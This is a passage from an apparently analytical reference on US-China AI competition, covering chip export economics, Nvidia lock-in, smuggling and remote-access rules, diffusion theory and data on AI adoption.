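s matters far more than d. Moving d from 0 to 1 lowers the ratio from 5 to 4.5, while moving s from 0 to 1 raises it from 5 back to 10. Huang talks as though s were close to 1, since he expects Huawei to make whatever Nvidia cannot sell. Amodei puts it near 0. He argues that nobody can get the Chinese "addicted" to American chips, because they are determined to build their own industry whatever the United States sells them.

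Counting chips instead of compute can overstate s. Patel put the computing power of Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of an H200's. If each H200 sold means that Huawei makes one fewer 910C, s is between 0.33 and 0.5, and the ratio falls to between 6 and 6.7. For s to reach 1, each H200 would have to displace two or three 910Cs.

As for d, Nvidia's customers want more chips than it can supply, which suggests that a chip sent to China leaves another buyer without one. That buyer may be in France or Japan, however, and American data centres are short of electricity. If A lacks the electricity to run another chip, selling that chip abroad does not reduce A's compute.

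Selling can raise the ratio above 10 in this example only if s is greater than 1, meaning that each unit sold removes more than one unit of B's own production. That could happen over several years. Suppose the sale displaces nothing at first, but Huawei loses revenue and B's factories make 4 fewer units in each of the next three years. B is 10 units better off after the first year, 6 after the second and 2 after the third, but 2 units worse off after the fourth. Sacks's case for selling older chips depends on something like this happening. Amodei expects the decisive period to fall within the next several years, so the gain from selling may come too late. He says he would oppose the sales even if that period were further off.

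The ratio can also be turned into time, very roughly. In 2025 Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware made a given level of ability about four times cheaper to train each year. If compute were all that separated two countries, the one behind would trail by

log(ratio) / log(4) years

This gives 20 months at a ratio of 10 and 14 months at a ratio of 5, so the sale in the second row of the table would shorten A's lead by six months. Amodei's own figures for DeepSeek roughly fit the formula. He guessed that the company had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American developers, which by the formula would put it 6 to 10 months behind, and he judged its V3 model to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. But both figures are his estimates, and DeepSeek trained V3 on only a fraction of its chips. The formula also leaves out what a follower can learn by copying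 the leader, which would shorten the delay.

Sales as large as B's own production would not be far from recent ones. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 120,000 chips. If they were all H200s, a year of sales at that pace would match between 640,000 and 1.4 million of Huawei's 910C chips. The Rhodium Group's low estimate of Huawei's output in 2027 is 1.2 million processors.

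Refusing to sell does not limit B to its own production either, because chips can be smuggled. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). If smugglers bring in 2 units, the ratio without a sale falls from 10 to 8.3. Amodei argued in 2025 that the scale of smuggling is limited, because traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

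### Huang's replies

Huang told Patel that China already has enough compute. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary hardware, which China has in abundance, and that China makes 60 percent or more of the world's mainstream chips. The 60 percent share is weak evidence of China's AI capacity, because mainstream chips mostly go into products like cars and household appliances. If he is right about Mythos, export controls cannot stop China from training a model like it, though they could still limit how soon it does so and how many copies it runs.

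Smith finds this reply incoherent. He asks why developers pay enough for Nvidia's chips to earn it about $120 billion a year in profit if they could do as well by wiring together cheap older ones. He also points out that Huang himself described Chinese researchers as limited in compute. Smith's argument shows that worse chips put Chinese developers at a disadvantage, but not how large that disadvantage is for a state that cares more about having one strategic model than about what it costs. Smith calls the opposing case coherent, but says it relies on many assumptions.

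Huang's second reply is that energy makes up for weaker chips. China has so much spare electricity, he said, that it can connect four or ten times as many 7-nanometre chips and ignore how much power they waste. He regards those chips as roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers had trained most of the models then in use. Patel answered that Chinese chips also use older memory, which may deliver data at close to a tenth the speed of the newest kind. Huang thought good networking could make up for this too.

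But electricity cannot replace chips that nobody has made. The compute a country can use is

output per chip × the smaller of (chips it has, chips it can power)

Huang says that power limits how much computing the United States can run. He also says that China has empty data centres with the power already connected. If so, China is limited by chips and can put every imported chip straight to use. Abundant energy would let China catch up once its factories produced enough chips. Until then, it makes an Nvidia chip more valuable to China, as Patel also concluded.

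Huang's third reply is that algorithms matter more than hardware. He said clever computer science can yield a tenfold gain, and that China's many AI researchers are therefore its real advantage. Amodei agrees that methods improve quickly but denies that this makes chips less important. When a new method halves the cost of training a model, developers spend the same money or more on a better model rather than buy half as many chips, because a better model is worth so much to them.

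A better algorithm in effect multiplies the compute a developer has. If both countries learn a method that doubles what each chip achieves, A's 100 units act like 200 and B's 10 act like 20, so A still has ten times as much. Huang's reply would work if China found a tenfold improvement and kept it secret. But Amodei expected American developers to be using DeepSeek's methods soon too. China's policy of publishing its models also makes secrecy harder, since anyone who downloads the weights can study how the model is built. And if Chinese researchers do get more from each chip, they would also get more from each chip that Nvidia sold them.

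Huang proposed that American and Chinese researchers address the danger from hacking by talking and agreeing on what not to use AI for. Such talks could go ahead whether or not Nvidia sells to China. Someone would also have to check that both sides kept to the agreement, and Huang did not say how.

Huang did agree with Patel that the United States should stay ahead. In his written testimony to the Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wanted America to get the newest chips first and to have more of them than any other country. He thereby conceded that both timing and quantity matter. But a ratio of 4.5 would satisfy that principle as well as a ratio of 10, and he and Amodei disagree about whether the difference is worth giving up a market.

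## The case that models are interchangeable and use is what counts

Huang's remark that the society that uses AI most will gain most from it suggests a third view, in which neither market share nor a lead of a few months matters much. If many suppliers offer good models, and each new ability spreads among them within months, a country gains little from supplying models and a great deal from using them well.

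Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that once models are cheap and abundant, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them best across an economy. In spring 2026 he put the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even though Washington had tightened chip controls in the meantime. New Chinese models at the time performed within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

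He also doubts that a government could turn a short lead into military power. American forces can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and he cites reports that they planned operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A three-month lead would end during a wait that long. But a government can speed up certification in an emergency, and some uses don't require it. Anthropic's partners, for example, began fixing their software as soon as they had Mythos. Graylin replies that OpenAI's GPT 5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched Mythos at hacking. That shows the lead was short, which Patel had already accepted.

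### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives this view its historical basis in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, even if somebody else invented it. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Many other scholars think a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

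On his account, skills determine how fast a technology spreads. A few scientists can invent a machine, but fitting it to mills, railways and offices takes thousands of ordinary engineers. Countries that train many such engineers adopt the technology widely, and productivity then rises across the economy, often decades after the invention. British mechanics' institutes trained them in evening lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and universities trained them for computing through computer science degrees.

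Japan is Ding's test case. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so the older theory predicted that Japan would replace the United States as the economic leader, which never happened. Computers spread faster and more widely through American businesses, which had a broader supply of software engineers, and the American economy had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

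In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a journal roundtable on Ding's book, David Kang says he thinks Japan was simply too small to catch up and later grew slowly because it avoided economic reform. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total American output. Those two figures can't be based on the same prices. With half the population of the United States and 85 percent of its output per person, Japan would have had an economy about 43 percent as large. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the very strong yen of the time, so Kang's objection still has some merit. Japan's case shows that leading new industries was not enough to make it the leading economy, but slow diffusion is only one possible reason.

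Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that the theory identifies a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding answers that researchers can spot one early, for instance by counting the kinds of patent that use its vocabulary. Drezner also points out that if the benefits take decades to arrive, the theory gives politicians little to act on.

The theory does not inherently favour China. Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI because it has more of the necessary engineers throughout its economy. He worries that the US government is too focused on protecting its inventions to notice this advantage.

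### If AI automates research

The most serious objection is that AI, unlike electricity, may do the work of invention itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise part of this objection in the roundtable when they ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and spreads by replicating itself. Ding's reply doesn't address the question.

A simple formula shows what depends on it:

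yearly gain = saving on each task where AI is used × share of work that uses it

Suppose country A gets a model that cuts the cost of any task it is used for by 10 percent, and uses it in a fifth of its work, so it saves 2 percent of its costs each year. Country B gets an equally good model six months later but uses it in two-fifths of its work, so it saves 4 percent each year. One year after A began, both have saved 2 percent of a year's costs, and from then on B is ahead.

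B's advantage depends on the models staying roughly equal. If A's model saved more than twice as much per task as B's, A would gain more each year despite using it less. Amodei expects something like this, because each generation of AI can help build the next. AI that could do an engineer's job would also weaken Ding's argument about skills, since a country with too few trained engineers could rent AI to do the work.

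The narrowing gap that Graylin reports is only partial evidence against the objection, which concerns what happens once AI does most of the research. Even then, people would have to rebuild production lines, change hospital procedures and persuade regulators. Those tasks would slow the leader's gains in the wider economy, though not necessarily in hacking or AI research.

### Evans on models as infrastructure

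The technology analyst Benedict Evans gives the business version of the third view in *Ways to think about token pricing*, an essay from July 2026. He argues that models are on course to become low-margin infrastructure, while companies that build products on top of them take most of the value.

Evans's closest comparison is mobile data. Over 20 years, traffic grew by several orders of magnitude and the industry's revenue reached about a trillion dollars a year. Yet network operators' share prices barely moved, and the rewards went to firms whose services ran over the networks. Evans sees the same conditions in AI. Around half a dozen developers build frontier models of similar ability, using mostly the same science and data. Nobody has found a network effect, which would make a model more valuable to each user as more people used it. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI both returned to the top rankings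 within six months, which suggests that followers can still catch up.

Evans says repeatedly that nobody knows how this will end. He names several developments that could give model makers lasting power over prices:

- Most customers might turn out to need the very best model, and the best might keep improving faster than prices fall.
- Rising costs might drive out competitors, as they did in chipmaking, where the price of a leading factory doubled every four years until only TSMC remained at the frontier.
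- Models might do whole jobs without specialised software around them.
- Governments might restrict open models.

His claim is that at least one such change has to happen before models stop drifting towards commodity status.

In late 2026, closed models still cost OpenRouter's customers several times as much per token as open ones, so prices did not yet look like those of a commodity. Evans could attribute some of this gap to the shortage of computing capacity, which he expects to ease. His argument also concerns companies' profits, and a country may care about a supply that earns its makers very little, just as governments worry about losing electricity even though it is often a low-margin business.

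### The two loops in China's strategy

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts an American bet on the most capable models with a Chinese bet on deployment, and calls them different theories of how to win the competition. China's State Council made widespread adoption the central goal of its AI+ Initiative in August 2025, and set targets for science, industry and public services. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) explains how adoption might improve China's AI.

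Luong calls the first loop digital. A developer publishes a model's weights, other firms adapt the model, and their improvements help the next developer build a better model, which attracts more users. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance made it by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than building a base model for the purpose.

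The second loop is physical. A factory installs a model, its cameras and machines produce data, and engineers use the data to train a better model that can take on more of the work. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI analysed images from 5G cameras to improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, which saved more than a million yuan, or about $140,000, a year.

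Small models connect the two loops. A factory can adapt an open model to one task in days and run it on modest chips. Luong concludes that American export controls, which target the advanced chips needed for frontier training, hardly affect the physical loop.

The evidence for the digital loop is stronger, but its benefits don't stay in China. Anyone can join, as Cursor's developer did when it built Composer 2.5 on a Chinese model. The physical loop could be more exclusive because factories can keep their data private, but then one factory's data can't improve another's model. The Guangdong example shows a saving at a single site, but not that the data produced a better model for the rest of Chinese industry. Luong also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who wrote in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

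It is also unclear how far Beijing planned the open release of Chinese models. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or turned to it because of a chip shortage. Graylin attributes the releases mostly to commercial competition, saying that Alibaba published Qwen to sell cloud services and DeepSeek published its models to attract researchers.

### How African developers choose

If models are interchangeable, buyers should choose by price and fit and care little about which country a model comes from. Munga (2026) finds roughly this in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models because they can afford, obtain and freely modify them. Munga warns against reading this as a choice of China over America.

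The best example is Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they needed less compute to run and were small enough for phones. The developer could also train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. In this case an American company won back a user with a more suitable product, though one developer's decision can't show how often others switch.

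Munga thinks Washington should compete harder for such developers. She describes a second AI race, over whose models the world uses. She cites Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told the Senate in 2025 that America must win a "diffusion race" as well as an innovation race. But Ding uses "diffusion" to mean how widely a country's own economy uses a technology, whoever made it. By that definition, Uganda gains from Sunflower whether the base model is Chinese or American. A supplier that wins the race Munga describes may gain much less, because a developer who switched models once for a better fit can switch again.

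### How many people use AI

China's official figures on generative AI use come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports its latest count, and Wang's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) notes that the total is an estimate. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) adds a figure for manufacturers. Microsoft publishes estimates for many countries, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports its latest figure for the United States.

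| Source and period | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC, end of June 2026 | Over 700 million, more than 50% | – | Users of generative AI, as a share of the population |
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | – | 33.0% | People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% | The same, with weaker coverage of China |
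| People's Daily, June 2026 | Over 30% | – | Larger manufacturers that use AI of any kind |

Which country is ahead depends on whose count is used. Microsoft's figure of 16.3 percent would mean about 160 million working-age users in China, less than a quarter of the CNNIC's total some months later. The CNNIC's figure fits better with the 324 million monthly users that Doubao alone had in June 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), those data come from more than a billion Windows devices. Windows data are a poor measure of AI use in a country where many people use AI through Chinese phone applications.

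Microsoft's ranking does support the third view in one respect, since a country can evidently use AI widely without supplying it. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 percent and Singapore follows with 64.3 percent, though neither is a major supplier of frontier models. The United States is a major supplier but ranks 21st.

None of these counts measures productive use throughout an economy, which is the subject of Ding's theory. They give equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and an engineer who uses one to redesign a factory. In the CNNIC's report, 76 percent of Chinese users said they used AI to answer questions, while only 32.5 percent said they used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides.

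### Four ways a concern can outlast replacement

Suppose the third view is right about models, and the Nairobi clinic can replace the one behind its assistant in an afternoon. Switching still solves a problem with a foreign supplier only if somebody notices it in time, has an alternative, and can undo the damage by changing supplier. A worry can therefore remain in four ways even when the model is easy to replace. The list is this reference's own and does not appear in the works discussed above.

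The harm may come before anyone can switch models. If attackers use a hidden flaw in the model to copy the clinic's patient files, they will still have those files even if the clinic installs a different model the next morning.

Users may not notice the harm a model does. It might leave a certain symptom out of patient notes slightly too often, or answer political questions in a way that favors the government of the country where it was developed. Nurses would have no reason to replace an assistant that seemed to work.

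Chips and applications may have no substitute. The clinic can choose among many models, but its provider needs chips to run any of them. The clinic's records may also be stored in an application, in a form that no competitor's product can read.

Finally, last year's fees may already have paid for the supplier's next model or its country's next chip factory. The clinic can stop future payments, but it can't take back the advantage those fees gave the supplier or its country.

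A worry can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a hidden flaw can go unnoticed for a year and then let an attacker in within minutes. If a worry fits none of them, the clinic can deal with it by changing models and has little reason to worry about the supplier's market share.

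## Does selling chips keep buyers dependent?

The Nairobi clinic may be able to change its model in an afternoon, but whoever runs the model still needs chips. Huang and Sacks think a buyer that starts on American chips will find it hard to leave. A buyer can depend on Nvidia for two reasons. It may be locked in, with so much software written for Nvidia's chips that it stays even when a rival offers better value. Or it may be unable to get enough good chips from anyone else. Past sales can cause lock-in, but a shortage of alternatives comes mostly from the limits of other companies' factories.

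### What holds a developer to Nvidia

Most AI researchers never write code for a particular chip. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and PyTorch passes each operation to a library written for the chip. On Nvidia's hardware, these libraries are part of CUDA and include cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and NCCL, which moves results between chips. Rival chipmakers supply their own libraries, so a simple PyTorch model often runs on their chips with few changes.

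Making a model run fast on a different chip is harder than making it run at all. In attention, for example, a language model compares each token with the ones before it. A chip can do this arithmetic faster than it can fetch the numbers from its main memory, so the programmer cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory inside the processor and finishes with each tile before fetching the next. A chip with a different amount of fast memory needs different tiles and often a different order of work. Code tuned for one chip may therefore leave another waiting for data most of the time.

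Networking also makes it harder for buyers to switch suppliers. Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 processors share very fast links, and developers split their models to suit those racks. If they move to a system with slower links or smaller groups of chips, they have to split the model again.

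Customers also rely on Nvidia's engineers. Huang told Patel that Nvidia assigns a huge number of them to AI developers, and that their tuning often doubles a model's speed. He compared the company's chips to Formula 1 cars, which many people could drive but few could push to the limit. A customer that leaves gives up this help and has to retrain its staff. But if customers' own engineers often get only half of a chip's potential speed, their experience with CUDA is worth less than it seems.

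### Moving a model to other chips

Switching to another maker's chips is easiest for inference, because the weights are the same numbers on any chip. Engineers load the file, convert it if the new chip does not support its number format, replace the kernels, and check that the answers match the old ones. Users send the same requests as before and may not notice the change. For popular open-weight models, other developers have often done most of this work already. For instance, the free program vLLM runs many of these models on chips from several makers.

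Moving training to a different type of chip is riskier than moving inference. The developer needs further kernels to calculate how each weight should change, and thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, during which one faulty link can halt them all. Different types of chip also round numbers slightly differently, and a small error repeated over many thousands of steps can spoil a model after the developer has spent most of its budget. A developer that is short of compute therefore has good reason to keep training on hardware it trusts and move only its inference.

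AI may lower both costs. Patel suggested that AI is becoming especially good at writing kernels, because a computer can automatically check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. Huang said Nvidia already uses a great deal of AI to write its own. But the same tools help rivals more, because rivals lack Nvidia's large library of tuned code. If AI cut the Jakarta telecoms company's cost of moving from $5 million to $500,000, the $3 million it would save on a thousand chips would easily justify the move.

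### Developers that have left, and why

Large developers do leave Nvidia, even for training. Patel pointed out that Anthropic and Google had trained Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the three best models at the time, on Google's TPU chips. Anthropic had just agreed to take several more gigawatts of TPUs. OpenAI still relied mostly on Nvidia, but it wrote kernels in its own language, Triton, which also works with other makers' chips.

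Huang replied that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and in Amazon's Trainium chips. He said Anthropic chose those chips because Google and Amazon made the multibillion-dollar investments it needed early on, when Nvidia could not. This explanation gives little support to the lock-in claim, because if a supplier's money can draw a leading developer away from CUDA, cheap loans from Chinese state banks might draw others away too.

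Huang also doubted that customers would save much by leaving Nvidia. He put Nvidia's gross margin at 70 percent of the price and the margin on custom chips at about 65 percent. At those margins, a chip that costs $3,000 to make would sell for $10,000 from Nvidia and about $8,600 as a custom chip, a saving of 14 percent. If he is right, many customers may stay because the alternatives are only slightly cheaper, so their staying is weak evidence of how hard it would be to switch.

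Patel's comparison with Tesla and Apple only partly fits Nvidia. Huawei did launch its first Ascend training chip in 2019, when Nvidia could still sell China its best hardware. But Huang says Nvidia kept nearly the whole Chinese market until export controls began, a position neither Tesla nor Apple ever had there.

Huang's example of x86 is an imperfect fit for AI. x86 lasted partly because businesses relied on old programs that nobody was going to rewrite. A large AI developer has its own source code and rewrites many of its kernels for each new generation of Nvidia chips anyway.

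### Nvidia's record in China

China should be the best test of lock-in, because Nvidia once dominated the market and then lost most of it. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reports that Huang put the company's share at 95 percent before export controls. In 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia's most advanced AI chips from China, and the company designed weaker ones that met the limits. The H20 was the version on sale at the start of 2025.

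In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales. It granted licences in August in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Chinese regulators reportedly told technology companies not to buy the chips Nvidia had designed to meet American rules. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

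That figure was for one point in time, not the whole year. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research that Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Sales before the April decision probably explain much of the difference.

In December 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put the change into effect a month later. Its officials had presumed they would refuse such licences, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required them to judge each application on its merits. Under the conditions, a chipmaker could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to customers in the United States, and buyers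 had to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter would normally mean more chips than that, so some may have been sold but not let in. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

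Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent after the US government limited what customers there could buy and the Chinese government then limited what they could accept. Because those customers did not leave by choice, we can infer little from the fall about how strong the lock-in was.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies kept using Nvidia's chips by other routes. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips used remotely in other countries probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Hutong estimates, according to Kok and colleagues, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. If both estimates refer to the same total, smuggled chips supply a little under a fifth of it.

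Renting chips abroad was generally legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export of the computer. A developer in Beijing could therefore send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on chips it could not legally import, and download the weights.

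Renting can be hard to tell from smuggling, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of the imported chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them in further warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a separate case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have required more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred.

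*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, compares Taiwan's exports with China's imports as a rough check on how many servers reach China through other countries. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China, so most of those servers must have passed through other countries.

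Some are ordinary servers that need no licence. But the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. Using private data as well, they conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is at least 750,000 to 1 million chips, around 20 times the number of licensed H200s.

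Companies that go to this much trouble clearly want Nvidia's chips, but lock-in is only one possible reason. Nvidia's chips are also better than Chinese ones, and a developer that can't get enough compute will take whatever it can find.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is the main alternative, and it is improving. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced that the training version of its Ascend 960 would arrive three quarters early. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Huang told the podcast host Patel that Chinese firms make up for the weaker 910C by using twice as many, and that Huawei had already shipped "millions" of chips.

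Memory and processors are both bottlenecks. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own version without naming the source. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the newest chips.

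Chinese chipmakers are nevertheless taking over their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of 90 percent for domestic chips as a group. With chips this scarce in China, though, a 90 percent share would mostly show what customers could get, not that they preferred Huawei or that Huawei had chips to spare for buyers abroad.

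### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States closed most of the legal route for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the supplier knows will provide significant compute to a company with its headquarters or parent in China. The requirement also applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for a social media feed.

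"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that work as a single system count as one. Garcia Herrero says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

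Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. It leaves at least one gap, because Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note.

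Another part of the rule restricts the supply of Chinese substitutes by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. TSMC suspended some of their orders and began steering designers towards much older manufacturing processes, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

According to the same story, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Within two weeks of the rule, it was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget, including rentals, to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were also shifting spending, partly to chips of their own design. All three were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule before deciding how much to move. Among smaller developers, Z.ai had fallen behind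 schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

The rule also affected other countries. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026), and many projects there counted on Chinese customers. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance. The rule is therefore in tension with the American export programme, because it makes chips harder to buy in some of the countries where the United States wants its technology to become standard. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures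 Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

These first reactions suggest that Chinese firms depend on Nvidia more because Chinese chips are in short supply than because of its software. The people who spoke to Reuters said switching to Chinese chips would be difficult because Chinese factories could not meet demand. If software lock-in were the main problem, they would probably have worried most about rewriting their code. Executives and analysts also expected Chinese chips to slow the development of models, and the work of rewriting software may be part of the reason.

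Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected how much compute Chinese firms could use through overseas data centres. To show the rough size of the shortage, the table converts that projection into a number of Huawei 910C chips, using Patel's figure that each is equivalent to a third to a half of an H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory.

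| | Overseas compute, in H100s | Huawei 910Cs needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | About 1 million | 2 to 3 million |
| End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 5.6 to 8.4 million |

The Rhodium Group's highest estimate of Chinese output in 2027 is a little over 6 million Ascend processors. That would barely cover the smaller figure for the number needed at the end of that year, and Huawei's existing customers want those chips too. Newer Ascend models would reduce the number needed, but a memory shortage would limit production.

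American chips had thus left Chinese developers vulnerable to a cut-off. But they had also provided nearly a third of those developers' compute, a serious drawback for anyone who judges the contest by the ratio of American to Chinese compute. And Washington could exploit the vulnerability only by ending much of the business that supporters of the ecosystem view want to protect. As Huang predicted, money is now moving to Huawei and its Chinese rivals. Their factories can't make many more chips next year, but the money could pay for better designs and more capacity later.

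### American chips that run Chinese models

The November rule covers compute that data centres provide to Chinese companies, but it does not stop an American company from running a Chinese model for customers elsewhere. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) argue in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that this creates a conflict in American policy, because the success of American chips is undermining the government's aims for models.

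American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, and three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have more than half of the cloud market. Inference providers such as Together AI and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips for customers around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia publishes tools that help customers run Chinese models on its chips.

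Huang expected buyers who adopt Chinese models to order Huawei chips next, but so far they run the models on American chips. This counts against that part of his argument, but less than it seems to, because Huawei has had few chips to sell them.

Whether this arrangement harms the United States depends on which view of the competition is right:

- **The largest ecosystem wins.** The United States gains in chips and cloud services and loses in models. Huang told Patel that he counts it as good news when a model runs best on American technology. The Trump administration wants American models to win as well, so for it the result is mixed. But if customers find chips harder to replace than models, the United States holds the more valuable layer.
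- **Capability and compute decide.** The loss is small. A provider that runs DeepSeek's model in Virginia or Jakarta for local customers gives DeepSeek no chips to train the next one. It may send money, since Moonshot requires companies that offer Kimi K3 and sell more than $20 million a year to negotiate terms with it. The chips could also have run American models instead.
- **Use is what counts.** Everyone who gets a cheaper or more suitable model gains, including American firms. The nationality of the model matters little as long as customers can replace it.

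Feldgoise and colleagues see a greater loss than this, because they think wide use of Chinese models gives Beijing soft power as well as revenue. But an American provider can replace a Chinese model with an American one on the same chips whenever its customers ask, so the Chinese model will stay in use only as long as those customers have reasons to keep it.

### How to tell lock-in from better chips

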